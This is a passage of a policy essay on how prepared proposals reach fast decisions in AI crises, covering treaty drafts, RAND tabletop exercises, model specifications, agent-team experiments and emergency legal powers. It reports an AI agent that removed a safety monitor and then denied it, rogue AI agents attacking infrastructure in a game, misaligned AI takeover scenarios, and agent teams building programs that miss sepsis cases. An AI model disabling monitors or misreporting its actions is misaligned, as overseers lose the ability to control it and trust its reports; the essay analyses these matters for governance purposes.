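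The missing 1.5 per cent of chips may matter less than it seems. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimates that a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the previous computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. By the same rule, 1.5 per cent of the chips would allow about 1.5 per cent of the old speed. Over many years, though, *AI 2027* predicts that the side that is better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

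*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full example treaty with detailed commentary. It concedes that such a deal would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets through inspections. In 2008, by contrast, the US Treasury had options but no draft text. Diplomats could start from this treaty draft immediately, but they couldn't yet verify that the other side was obeying it.

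The politics are even further behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that Plan A makes sense only to someone who connects them. The reader also asks why a frightened government wouldn't simply take over the companies, since that is easier to explain to voters and the legal authority exists.

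I find the second objection stronger, because a plan with low odds can still be worth the effort. The project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", and verification equipment could be useful for a narrower deal. But in several of the cases so far, a simple measure under existing authority has prevailed over a more elaborate one, and nationalisation would have that advantage here.

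Some people inside the labs have become more open to a slowdown since July. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Such statements may shift opinion in the industry, but a treaty would still need two governments to sign it.

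### Officials around a table

The research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After", in which ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security. They have two hours and no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, experts brief the players on a crisis, and the players decide how to respond, with courses of action offered by their imaginary staff. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in the first year or so, and *"Day After" AGI Games*, also from RAND, now puts the total in the hundreds.

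*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published account of such an exercise. It describes four sessions in 2025 in which 50 players faced a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. About a third of the players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

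The players struggled mainly because the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, which China would be unlikely to give during a mobilisation. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

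They also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure, but had no list of what to unplug first or how. So they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was familiar but not detailed enough. They asked for several things that they thought the government lacked:

- a way to shut down particular machines, worked out with the companies that make them
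- a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI
- rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks
- a plan, written before the crisis, for finding and stopping infected systems

When they had to fight the AI without such a plan, they improvised ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Players in another scenario relied more on ordinary policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions that began with reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had already built it and asked for government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, which are standard ways to help an industry. Those who thought the first country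 to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. All the players had the same two hours, so they differed because of a belief about the technology. An official who is sure there is no time may skip the usual consultation even when there is enough time for it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of an exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which public-health specialists had wanted for decades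 for reasons unrelated to AI.

RAND also used this format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival released a model that had the same abilities and that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company no longer solved the problem. International talks were too slow to help.

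These officials also discussed using the crisis as a policy entrepreneur would, to get money and support for lasting institutions. Independent technical testing and the other things they wanted to build would have been most useful before the crisis began.

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game in which two teams represent states and two represent technology firms. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others will do. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, much as it is in Kingdon's theory. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in total. International agreements emerged repeatedly but were often hard to sustain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Players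 make up their own policy actions, so the results provide little evidence about whether they would have taken a ready-made one.

### How far to trust the games

Exercises are good at exposing gaps. If a dozen experienced people can't say who could order a fleet of delivery robots to stop, then either nobody has that power or the people who need it don't know about it, which is nearly as bad in a crisis. Exercises also reveal missing contacts. These findings don't depend on the scenario being likely, and anyone can check them afterwards against the statute book or a list of phone numbers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports some of these findings, since officials used an export law written for other purposes and had no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was.

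The lists of missing plans deserve more caution. RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and playbooks that players wanted, including ones that the discussion only implied, so every session was likely to produce some. The lists don't show that having the plans would have changed the outcome. Smith and colleagues proposed to test this by giving later groups some of the missing capabilities, or a ready-made playbook to criticise. Giving only half of the groups the playbook would come close to an experiment on Kingdon's claim about prepared proposals.

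It is even harder to learn from these exercises how real leaders would behave. Players advise an imaginary President, but they have no donors or rivals, and nobody blames them if their advice fails. The organisers mostly invited people already interested in AI, whereas only some of the officials at a real meeting would be. A scriptwriter would also be unlikely to have the crucial warning arrive on a call about something else, as it did in June.

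Running a scenario hundreds of times doesn't make it more probable. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. RAND's designers assume that US policy on advanced AI will develop mainly through crises, and *Intelligence Rising* is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so if crises were rare, neither series of games would show it. The scenarios also aren't independent of the games. *AI 2027* grew partly out of tabletop exercises, which would partly explain any resemblance between it and what players do.

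### If change comes more slowly

Many people who study AI do not expect events like those of October 2027. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new invention. Laws, courts, insurers and elections would then have time to respond, and Kingdon's theory would need little adjustment. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could do harm, for instance by concentrating control of AI among a few people or organisations.

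The rapid gains of 2026 don't refute this argument, which is about how fast people adopt AI, not how fast it improves. A hospital may take years to adopt a system that already exists. The argument is weaker for AI labs, which can use a new model in their own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. In *AI 2027*, the trouble starts with this internal use. Slow adoption elsewhere could even make things worse, because the public would have felt few effects by the time a committee had to vote. The dispute therefore depends on whether the need for experiments, computing power and human judgement slows AI research as much as habits and regulations slow hospitals' adoption of AI.

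Ordinary politics also plays a larger part in the fast scenario than its critics sometimes acknowledge. A newspaper story leads to the committee's creation, employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, and public anger helps bring about the slowdown vote. Congress issues subpoenas and passes payments for displaced workers, but it doesn't decide the main question.

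Slow technical change wouldn't guarantee slow decisions. Kennedy had six days to decide in 1962, and the officials of June 2026 took about one day, though neither decision came during an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would mostly lengthen the time between crises, when legislators can correct what a small group did in a hurry.

The think tank CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* sets out five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, and recommends testing policies against all of them. Many of the items that RAND's players asked for would pass this test. A back channel to Beijing, or a team that can quickly trace a cyberattack, would be useful even if AI stalled next year. Plan A's agreement would be much harder to justify if AI progressed slowly, because both countries would pay for inspections and give up useful research to prevent an intelligence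 explosion that wasn't going to happen.

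## When AI systems advise or decide

In RAND's exercises, an imaginary staff gave the players a list of possible courses of action. In a real crisis, an AI system might write that list. Officials might also get used to accepting the system's first recommendation, or they might already have given it power to act without their approval.

### Drafting, advising and acting

| What the AI system does | What counts as the agenda | What counts as the window |
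|---|---|---|
| Drafts options for people | The options on the page that officials read | The time officials have before they choose |
| Gives advice that people usually follow | The problems it raises and the measure it recommends | The time in which somebody could still ask for an alternative |
| Acts within delegated powers | The conditions its instructions tell it to look for and act on | Mainly the period in which people write those instructions |

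Kingdon's theory needs the least change when AI only drafts options. A system can search a huge number of published reports in minutes, so officials are less likely to miss a good proposal because it is obscure. Their attention is still limited, so a minister with an hour to spare can compare perhaps four options, however many the system found. Officials still have to find the measure acceptable, and they still come and go, so softening up works much as Kingdon described.

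When people usually follow an AI system's advice, time pressure matters more, because a rushed official has less chance to question a recommendation. Advocates then have to soften up two groups: officials, who must trust the system, and the developer's staff, who write the guidance that shapes what it recommends. If many offices rely on one model, a new release also changes the participants in an unfamiliar way, by replacing an adviser in all those offices at once.

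A system with delegated powers may encounter a problem and act on it within seconds, which leaves almost no policy window unless its instructions require it to stop and ask someone. Advocates therefore have to persuade the people who train the system or set its permissions before the problem arises. Those people also decide which AI agents take part. Attention may be scarce even when a company runs thousands of copies, because each copy may look only at its own task.

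### What shapes AI advice

People already ask AI systems about policy, mostly for information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week. It reports that 5.75 per cent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Some of these involved professional policy research. About 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The figures don't show what people did with the answers.

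AI advice can change minds, at least among the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They expect officials to be harder to persuade. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet they choose advisers partly for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They may likewise follow only the AI advice they find appealing.

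The advice also depends on how people set up the system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients, whose requests ranged from managing hospital costs to evading sanctions. They compared a single AI consultant with teams of 11 or 12. Another Claude model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on ethical principles taken from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

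With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored worse than the single consultant. They scored better than the consultant when an independent ethics lead had authority over the team, and better still when a written safety document was also added. The gaps were smaller with most of the newer models. The grades measure how well a proposal fits the principles, not whether the advice would have worked.

### Model specifications as a place for proposals

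Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, which, like Anthropic's constitution, sets out how the company's AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Earlier cases showed how hard it is for an outsider to get a proposal to a small group in time. The outsider no longer needs to be invited to the group's discussions if a developer has trained the proposal into the model that the group consults.

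Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training material. TechInformed reports that Claude writes example conversations in which the constitution is relevant, writes answers that fit it and ranks possible answers, and that Anthropic trains later models on the results. Fortune (2026) describes Claude using the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own responses. A sentence in the constitution can therefore influence many training examples, though nobody can be sure what a model will learn from them.

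OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company writes and changes the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Outsiders can send comments but have no vote, though OpenAI credits public feedback with many past changes.

A proposal's strength depends on the level of authority OpenAI gives it:

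- Neither users nor outside developers can override a hard rule, such as the rule against helping to make a bomb.
- A user-level default, such as objectivity, holds unless somebody explicitly asks for something else.
- A guideline, such as one on tone, gives way to hints from the context.

The levels matter to an advocate because a revision can weaken a measure without changing its wording. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revision of the Spec on 29 October 2026 moved the principle on controlling an action's side effects from the highest level, "root", to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although the Claude model he consulted replied that it made no practical difference.

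The October revision reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He welcomed a new section under which GPT should support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and should report any disagreement or sign of its own misalignment. OpenAI also added a note that GPT should not delegate a forbidden step to get round a restriction, which is a useful rule for systems that can direct other systems.

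OpenAI can publish such changes quickly, but publishing them does not change models already in use. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the Spec and that it usually writes the Spec for behaviour zero to three months ahead. This makes the Spec less suited to long-range proposals. A clause about AI running most of a lab's research would seem premature until the lab had almost reached that point, and by then, on Kingdon's account, it would be late to start writing one. In a six-day crisis, the alternative is to put new guidance in the instructions that users or developers give the model directly. These take effect at once but rank below OpenAI's own rules.

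It is less clear how Anthropic's constitution changes. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* begins with how and when the company will amend it, which he calls the first question to ask about any constitution.

The form of a proposal matters too. Claude's constitution consists mostly of broad standards, not clear-cut rules, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the reason is that models must apply principles in new situations. A standard can cover events that nobody foresaw, as the second definition of "troubled assets" did in 2008, but it leaves the hard judgement to whoever applies it, in this case the model.

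MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of a judgement that people could work out beforehand. If an AI system is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident must the system be before it refuses? Under OpenAI's October text, GPT should raise considerations that people may have overlooked without substituting its own judgement for theirs. That suggests it would warn the President and then defer unless a hard rule applied, but it doesn't settle the level of confidence needed to refuse. A proposal that set this level, with worked examples near the boundary, would give trainers something definite to use. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

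### Whether written guidance changes what models do

OpenAI tests its models against scenarios based on the Spec and reports that compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models differ in much besides the text their trainers worked from, so the figures can't isolate the effect of that text. OpenAI also attributes a small part of the rise to judging older models by newer policies. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it had built got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

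Srinivasan and colleagues offer better evidence, because they changed the guidance and kept the model the same. In one task, Claude agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

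The models chose differently in teams. The standard team had one manager and eight coders, who each worked on a separate part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by the team than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 points for Opus 4.1. The last two were the weakest models in general capability.

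Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies, typically with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. They also checked whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table gives their estimates across the five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Gain over the standard team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
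|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The safety lead, a coder with authority to change any file, seems to have worked by getting someone to test and repair the whole program. The safety document, which contained the manager's requirements for the complete system, did not make agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their individual choices more cautious. This explanation of how the measures worked is less certain than the gains themselves, because it relies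 on a statistical adjustment and on another model's reading of the transcripts.

Only the combination of the lead and the document was reliable across models. Either one alone helped unevenly, and group chat and mutual review were unreliable. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough, nor was requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

The results were less clear-cut in a second task, a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The combination was again the most reliable remedy, but it still left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference than it had on sepsis.

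The experiment gives people preparing a proposal a reason to specify who will enforce it as well as what it requires. The officials in *AI 2027* agreed on an emergency shutdown but gave nobody the job of triggering it, and a team of AI agents can evidently have the same problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They put the guidance in the agents' instructions instead of their training, so their results apply most directly to rules an operator could add on the day of a crisis.

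### When a problem can wait for better AI

If AI can follow a good policy, it may also be able to write one, so perhaps people should wait until it can. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a strong form of this view, in which only alignment needs work now. The argument is that if superintelligent AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems.

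They agree in some cases. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, searching for them by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

Their test is whether the problem, or the last good chance to deal with it, comes before AI that can handle it. Preparation is worthwhile in several situations:

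- **The problem arrives early.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. More capable AI could not simply restore the balance later, because the same group would control it.
- **Early decisions set precedents.** Governments are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones they build later.
- **Some steps take years.** Officials need time to learn a subject, and treaties and new institutions need negotiation that AI might not speed up much.
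- **Agreement gets harder.** Almost everyone in the United States might now accept rules against a tiny group taking over the government. People who later see a chance to gain that power would resist them.

Preparation can also change when AI becomes useful, who may use it and what sort of advice it gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data for policy questions early and fixing the procurement and privacy rules that keep officials from using strong models. In some cases they suggest delaying the problem instead. For example, an agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now would leave time to consult better AI about how to govern space.

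The test is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires forecasting the order in which abilities and dangers will appear. Someone who expects excellent AI advice before any serious danger will leave much more until later. The balance of risks favours MacAskill and Moorhouse, because an unnecessary draft wastes some staff time, whereas a missed chance to limit somebody's power may not come back. That argument is weaker for early rules that are burdensome or hard to reverse.

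### If AI can draft a policy in minutes

A sceptic could accept all these exceptions and still see no point in drafting emergency laws in advance, because an AI system could write one in minutes when it is needed, using facts that earlier drafters did not have. The 2008 bank rescue partly supports this. Treasury officials wrote the final terms in four days, and they would have had to rework much of any more detailed draft from April. If AI can do such work well, storing detailed text for years loses much of its value.

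But drafting was rarely the only difficulty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department produced its letter to Anthropic within a day. A better draft might have described the security concern and spared the company's foreign engineers, but only Congress could have given the department clear legal power over remote use of a model. Officials can use even a good emergency draft immediately only if it fits an existing legal authority, and creating a suitable one requires votes and usually takes months.

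Legitimacy, meaning that people accept somebody's right to make a rule, also takes time. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in explaining why capable models still need a written Spec. People disagree about values, and "[i]ntelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Published rules let people object before the rules apply to them, and later changes have to be explicit. OpenAI is defending its own document, and its staff still approve the final text, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a law. A model could draft ten fair-looking ways to divide power over superintelligence without giving the losing side any reason to accept one.

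Officials also need reasons to trust the draft. At two minutes a page, one person would need 20 hours to read 20 alternative drafts of 30 pages each. Officials could ask another AI system to compare them, but then they would have to trust that system. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts and answers that people can check. That might happen quickly in mathematics, where proof is available, and more slowly in policy, where results take years and people dispute them. AI might also speed up persuasion, as the conspiracy-theory experiment suggests, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people who know AI can argue for anything may become harder to persuade.

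An early draft is useful even if nobody keeps its wording. OpenAI's staff found that they could often reach real consensus once they had stated the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Drafting an emergency law could help legislators in the same way, because they would have to settle who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. An AI system could then fill in the details during the crisis, within limits that people had already debated.

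## Where prepared proposals lay, and which were used

A draft law or order helps only if it reaches the people deciding before they have made their choice. The table applies the five questions about fast decisions to each case. The last two cases are invented, one from a story and one from an exercise, so they show what informed people find plausible rather than what leaders have done.

| Decision | Who decided, and how fast | Other options open? | Options on hand, and their authors | Who carried them | Revised later? |
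|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy and advisers, six days | Yes: air strike, invasion | Military plans; Schlei's August memo | Probably Katzenbach and Robert Kennedy | No; the OAS backed it the next day |
| Bank rescue law, 2008 | Congress, 15 days after Paulson asked | Yes: guarantees, more Fed lending | Four options by Kashkari and Swagel | Paulson and Bernanke | Yes, in practice, within ten days |
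| Purchase of bank shares, 2008 | Paulson, Bernanke and a few colleagues, ten days | Yes: auctions of bad assets | The same memo; officials wrote the terms in four days | Treasury staff | No |
| Altman's dismissal and return, 2023 | Four directors, then also Microsoft, staff and Altman, four days | Yes: a new chief executive, or a move to Microsoft | Sutskever's case for dismissal; no plan for the aftermath | Sutskever, then Microsoft and the staff | Yes, the directors gave way |
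| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Company leaders and board, about a year, with no alarm | Yes: keep the pause rule, or use an escape clause | A rewrite by the lead drafter; METR's 2023 clause | The lead drafter | Yes, four more versions by July |
| Limits on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, six weeks | Yes: general release | Staged release; a 2024 plan for vetted access | Not public | Yes, wider access from June |
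| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Perhaps six to ten officials, one day | Yes: test first, or a narrower order | Export controls, which officials had threatened two weeks earlier | The NSA pressed for controls; Jassy brought the new problem | Yes, withdrawn after 18 days |
| *Invented:* vote on Agent-4 | Ten-person committee, within about a month | Yes | Contract powers; the safety team's plan to shelve the model | Safety researchers, helped by a leak | Depends on the ending |
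| *Invented:* RAND's robot attack | Players as cabinet officials, two hours | Yes | No list of what to disconnect | An imaginary staff | Not tested |

In all seven real decisions, more than one option was still open, so each was a policy window and not just a deadline. The chosen measure had some earlier history in every case, as Kingdon would expect, but the amount varied widely. Schlei had written down a trigger, a duty to consult and a limit on force. The Treasury had one item on a list of four. The officials of June 2026 had a threat, and OpenAI's employees wanted back the chief executive they had had the week before.

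Reporters and historians trace the ancestry of measures that leaders adopt and seldom look for the ones left in a drawer, so the table makes preparation look more effective than it probably is. The ready proposals that failed are a useful check:

- The invasion of Cuba had detailed plans, but one version required 18 days of preparation.
- Feldstein's mortgage loans needed money from Congress before most members saw a crisis.
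- Zingales's plan to turn bank debt into shares needed a new bankruptcy law.
- The AI Diffusion Rule would have given officials a legal category for model weights, but the government had abandoned it a year earlier.
- Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing needed a new law, and he published it only two days before the June order.

Three of the five proposals needed Congress to act, and obscurity doesn't seem to explain any of the failures. An advocate with an unused proposal may therefore gain more from finding a way to carry it out under existing law than from publishing it again.

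The cases differ most in what happened after the decision. Kennedy's lawyers had considered whose approval he would need once the ships were at sea, and the quarantine held. OpenAI's directors and the Commerce Department both acted quickly without settling whose approval they would need afterward, and both retreated within three weeks. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that preparing for the week after a decision is as valuable as preparing for the day it is made.

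### Standing legal authority

A proposal moves fastest when somebody attaches it to a power that the law already grants. The Commerce Department's letter bound Anthropic on arrival. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describe several other federal powers that officials could use in an AI emergency:

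- Under the National Emergencies Act, a presidential declaration unlocks more than 130 powers in other statutes. The Act itself adds none.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate dealings with foreigners, but only if the emergency comes largely from abroad. Presidents have relied mainly on it in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.
- The Defense Production Act gives the President broad power over domestic industry, with or without an emergency. Its main provisions had expired by 1 November 2025, and Congress had not yet renewed them.
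- The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can give civilian agencies hours or days to fix a serious weakness. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect one company's remote-access software. It has no such power over an AI lab's own systems.

Congress can repeal a power or let it lapse, and a court can block a particular use, though usually after the window has closed. The more common trouble is that the power fits the problem poorly. Egan and colleagues think the economic powers act might play a key role in keeping hostile states away from American AI, but the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order argues that this route is even shakier than the export rules. The act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the Commerce Department's letter.

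Lawyers could work through that disagreement now, as Schlei did with the arguments about Cuba seven weeks before they were needed. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use export law in a more orderly way by publishing a control under 0Y521, a holding category on its list. Every developer could then see which technical features concern the government. Officials would first have to decide what those features are, and nothing in the June letter indicates that they had.

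### An agency's own files

A memo in an agency's files can reach the decision-maker within a day if the people who wrote it still work there. The Treasury's April 2008 list succeeded because Paulson and Bernanke had already read it.

But a memo that few people have seen is easy to ignore or throw away. A new agency head may not know it exists, and a new administration may dislike whoever wrote it. According to Just Security, President Trump's executive order of January 2025 scrapped a plan for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-team results, the findings from attacking a model to discover its faults. Seventeen months later, the department acted on such a finding, which had reached the government through a chief executive's phone call. The old plan might not have caught Amazon's bypass, but it would have given officials a regular way to receive such findings and other results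 to compare with this one.

### A company's binding policy

A written rule can work almost at once inside a company, because staff do not have to argue about the goal. Anthropic's policy led engineers and product teams to install the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the company can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when no model had yet reached the threshold that would have tested it.

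Anthropic's promises of June 2026 on security risks, release standards and malicious activity bind it more firmly than the earlier ones, because the Commerce Department can restore its licence requirement if the company breaks them. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says that the department "strong-armed" the company into changing its safety protocols. That is a harsh description of a negotiated settlement, but it reflects the outside pressure that the earlier promises lacked. The drawback is that the official who enforces the new promises also decides what counts as a breach.

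### The people a decider already calls

A trusted adviser can deliver a proposal in minutes. Katzenbach probably brought the substance of Schlei's legal work to the meeting of 19 October 1962, even if nobody there had the document. In June 2026 Jassy had a senior official's attention within hours.

Amodei's experience on 12 June shows that access to officials achieves little without their trust. He spoke to senior officials three times that afternoon, but they used none of the proposals he had just published. Rozenshtein notes that these included protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an administration official later blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export control order. A good proposal may need someone other than its author to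 present it.

Relying on personal contacts also means that officials deal with whatever they happen to hear about. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call this "governance by streetlight". They worry that labs may learn from it to share less. If a developer found dangerous biological abilities in its next model and no law required a report, its executives might hesitate to tell the government, which would then lose time it needed to build defences.

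### A model specification

There is no public evidence that a real emergency decision has depended on a model specification, so a specification is the least proven place for a proposal. A trained model can apply a clause in seconds, but adopting the clause and training the model on it may take months. The developer controls the text, and users can override many of the defaults. The closest thing to a success is the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which teams of AI agents behaved better when they had both a safety lead and a written safety document.

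Developers have a quicker route in the instructions they give a model at the start of each conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice telling Claude that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and later restored them. Claude could not have learned this in training, because the events came later. The notice also includes instructions to give a fair account of the subject without personal opinions. A developer could deliver an emergency rule in the same way, but it could delete the rule just as quickly, and people outside the company might not notice for some time.

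### Ready-made international texts

Diplomats can act much faster on a treaty already in force than on a draft. In October 1962, the Organization of American States backed the quarantine of Cuba within a day of Kennedy's speech, because the Rio Treaty and the body that voted on it already existed.

The best example of a useful draft is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. According to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the final agreement came faster because an American-led text was ready years before the politics changed. The text amended the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that countries were already carrying out, so negotiators did not have to create a new institution, whereas an AI treaty would have no such existing treaty to amend.

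Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an off-the-shelf agreement. Governments must agree beforehand on its scope, main duties and technical language. The rest should come in modules that negotiators can match to the crisis, with a procedure for later amendments. Those who carry it out should be able to use existing enforcement bodies. The example treaty on superintelligence from 2025 supplies plenty of language, but the governments that matter have not agreed on its scope, inspectors cannot yet check compliance, and any state can decline to sign.

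### The time test

A proposal can be used only if somebody finds it, clears it legally and gets it to the decider before the window closes. If those steps happen one after another, then

*time to find + time to clear + time to reach the decider < length of the window*

The three windows below roughly match real ones. One day is about what the officials had in June 2026, five days is between the lengths of the OpenAI crisis and Kennedy's deliberations, and three weeks is slightly longer than the talks that ended the June order. All the times for finding, clearing and reaching are illustrative assumptions.

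| Proposal | Find | Clear | Reach | Total | One day | Five days | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under a named power, checked by lawyers beforehand and held by an adviser | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | In time | In time | In time |
| Options memo in an agency's files, not yet checked | ½ day | 2 days | ½ day | 3 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| Published report by outsiders with no contact in the group | 3 days | 7 days | 5 days | 15 days | Too late | Too late | In time |

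Suppose the outsiders want their report to be usable in a five-day window. If they give it to a trusted adviser beforehand, finding it takes no time and getting it to the decision-maker takes half a day, but the lawyers still need seven days, so the total is seven and a half days. If they instead pay for the legal work in advance, government lawyers need only a day to check it, but the total is still nine days. They have to do both, which cuts the total to a day and a half, still too long for a one-day window.

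AI tools that search thousands of reports in minutes would save the three days spent finding a proposal, but little else, leaving 12 days. If such tools also cut legal clearance to two days, the total would fall to seven, mostly the time it takes strangers to get decision-makers' attention.

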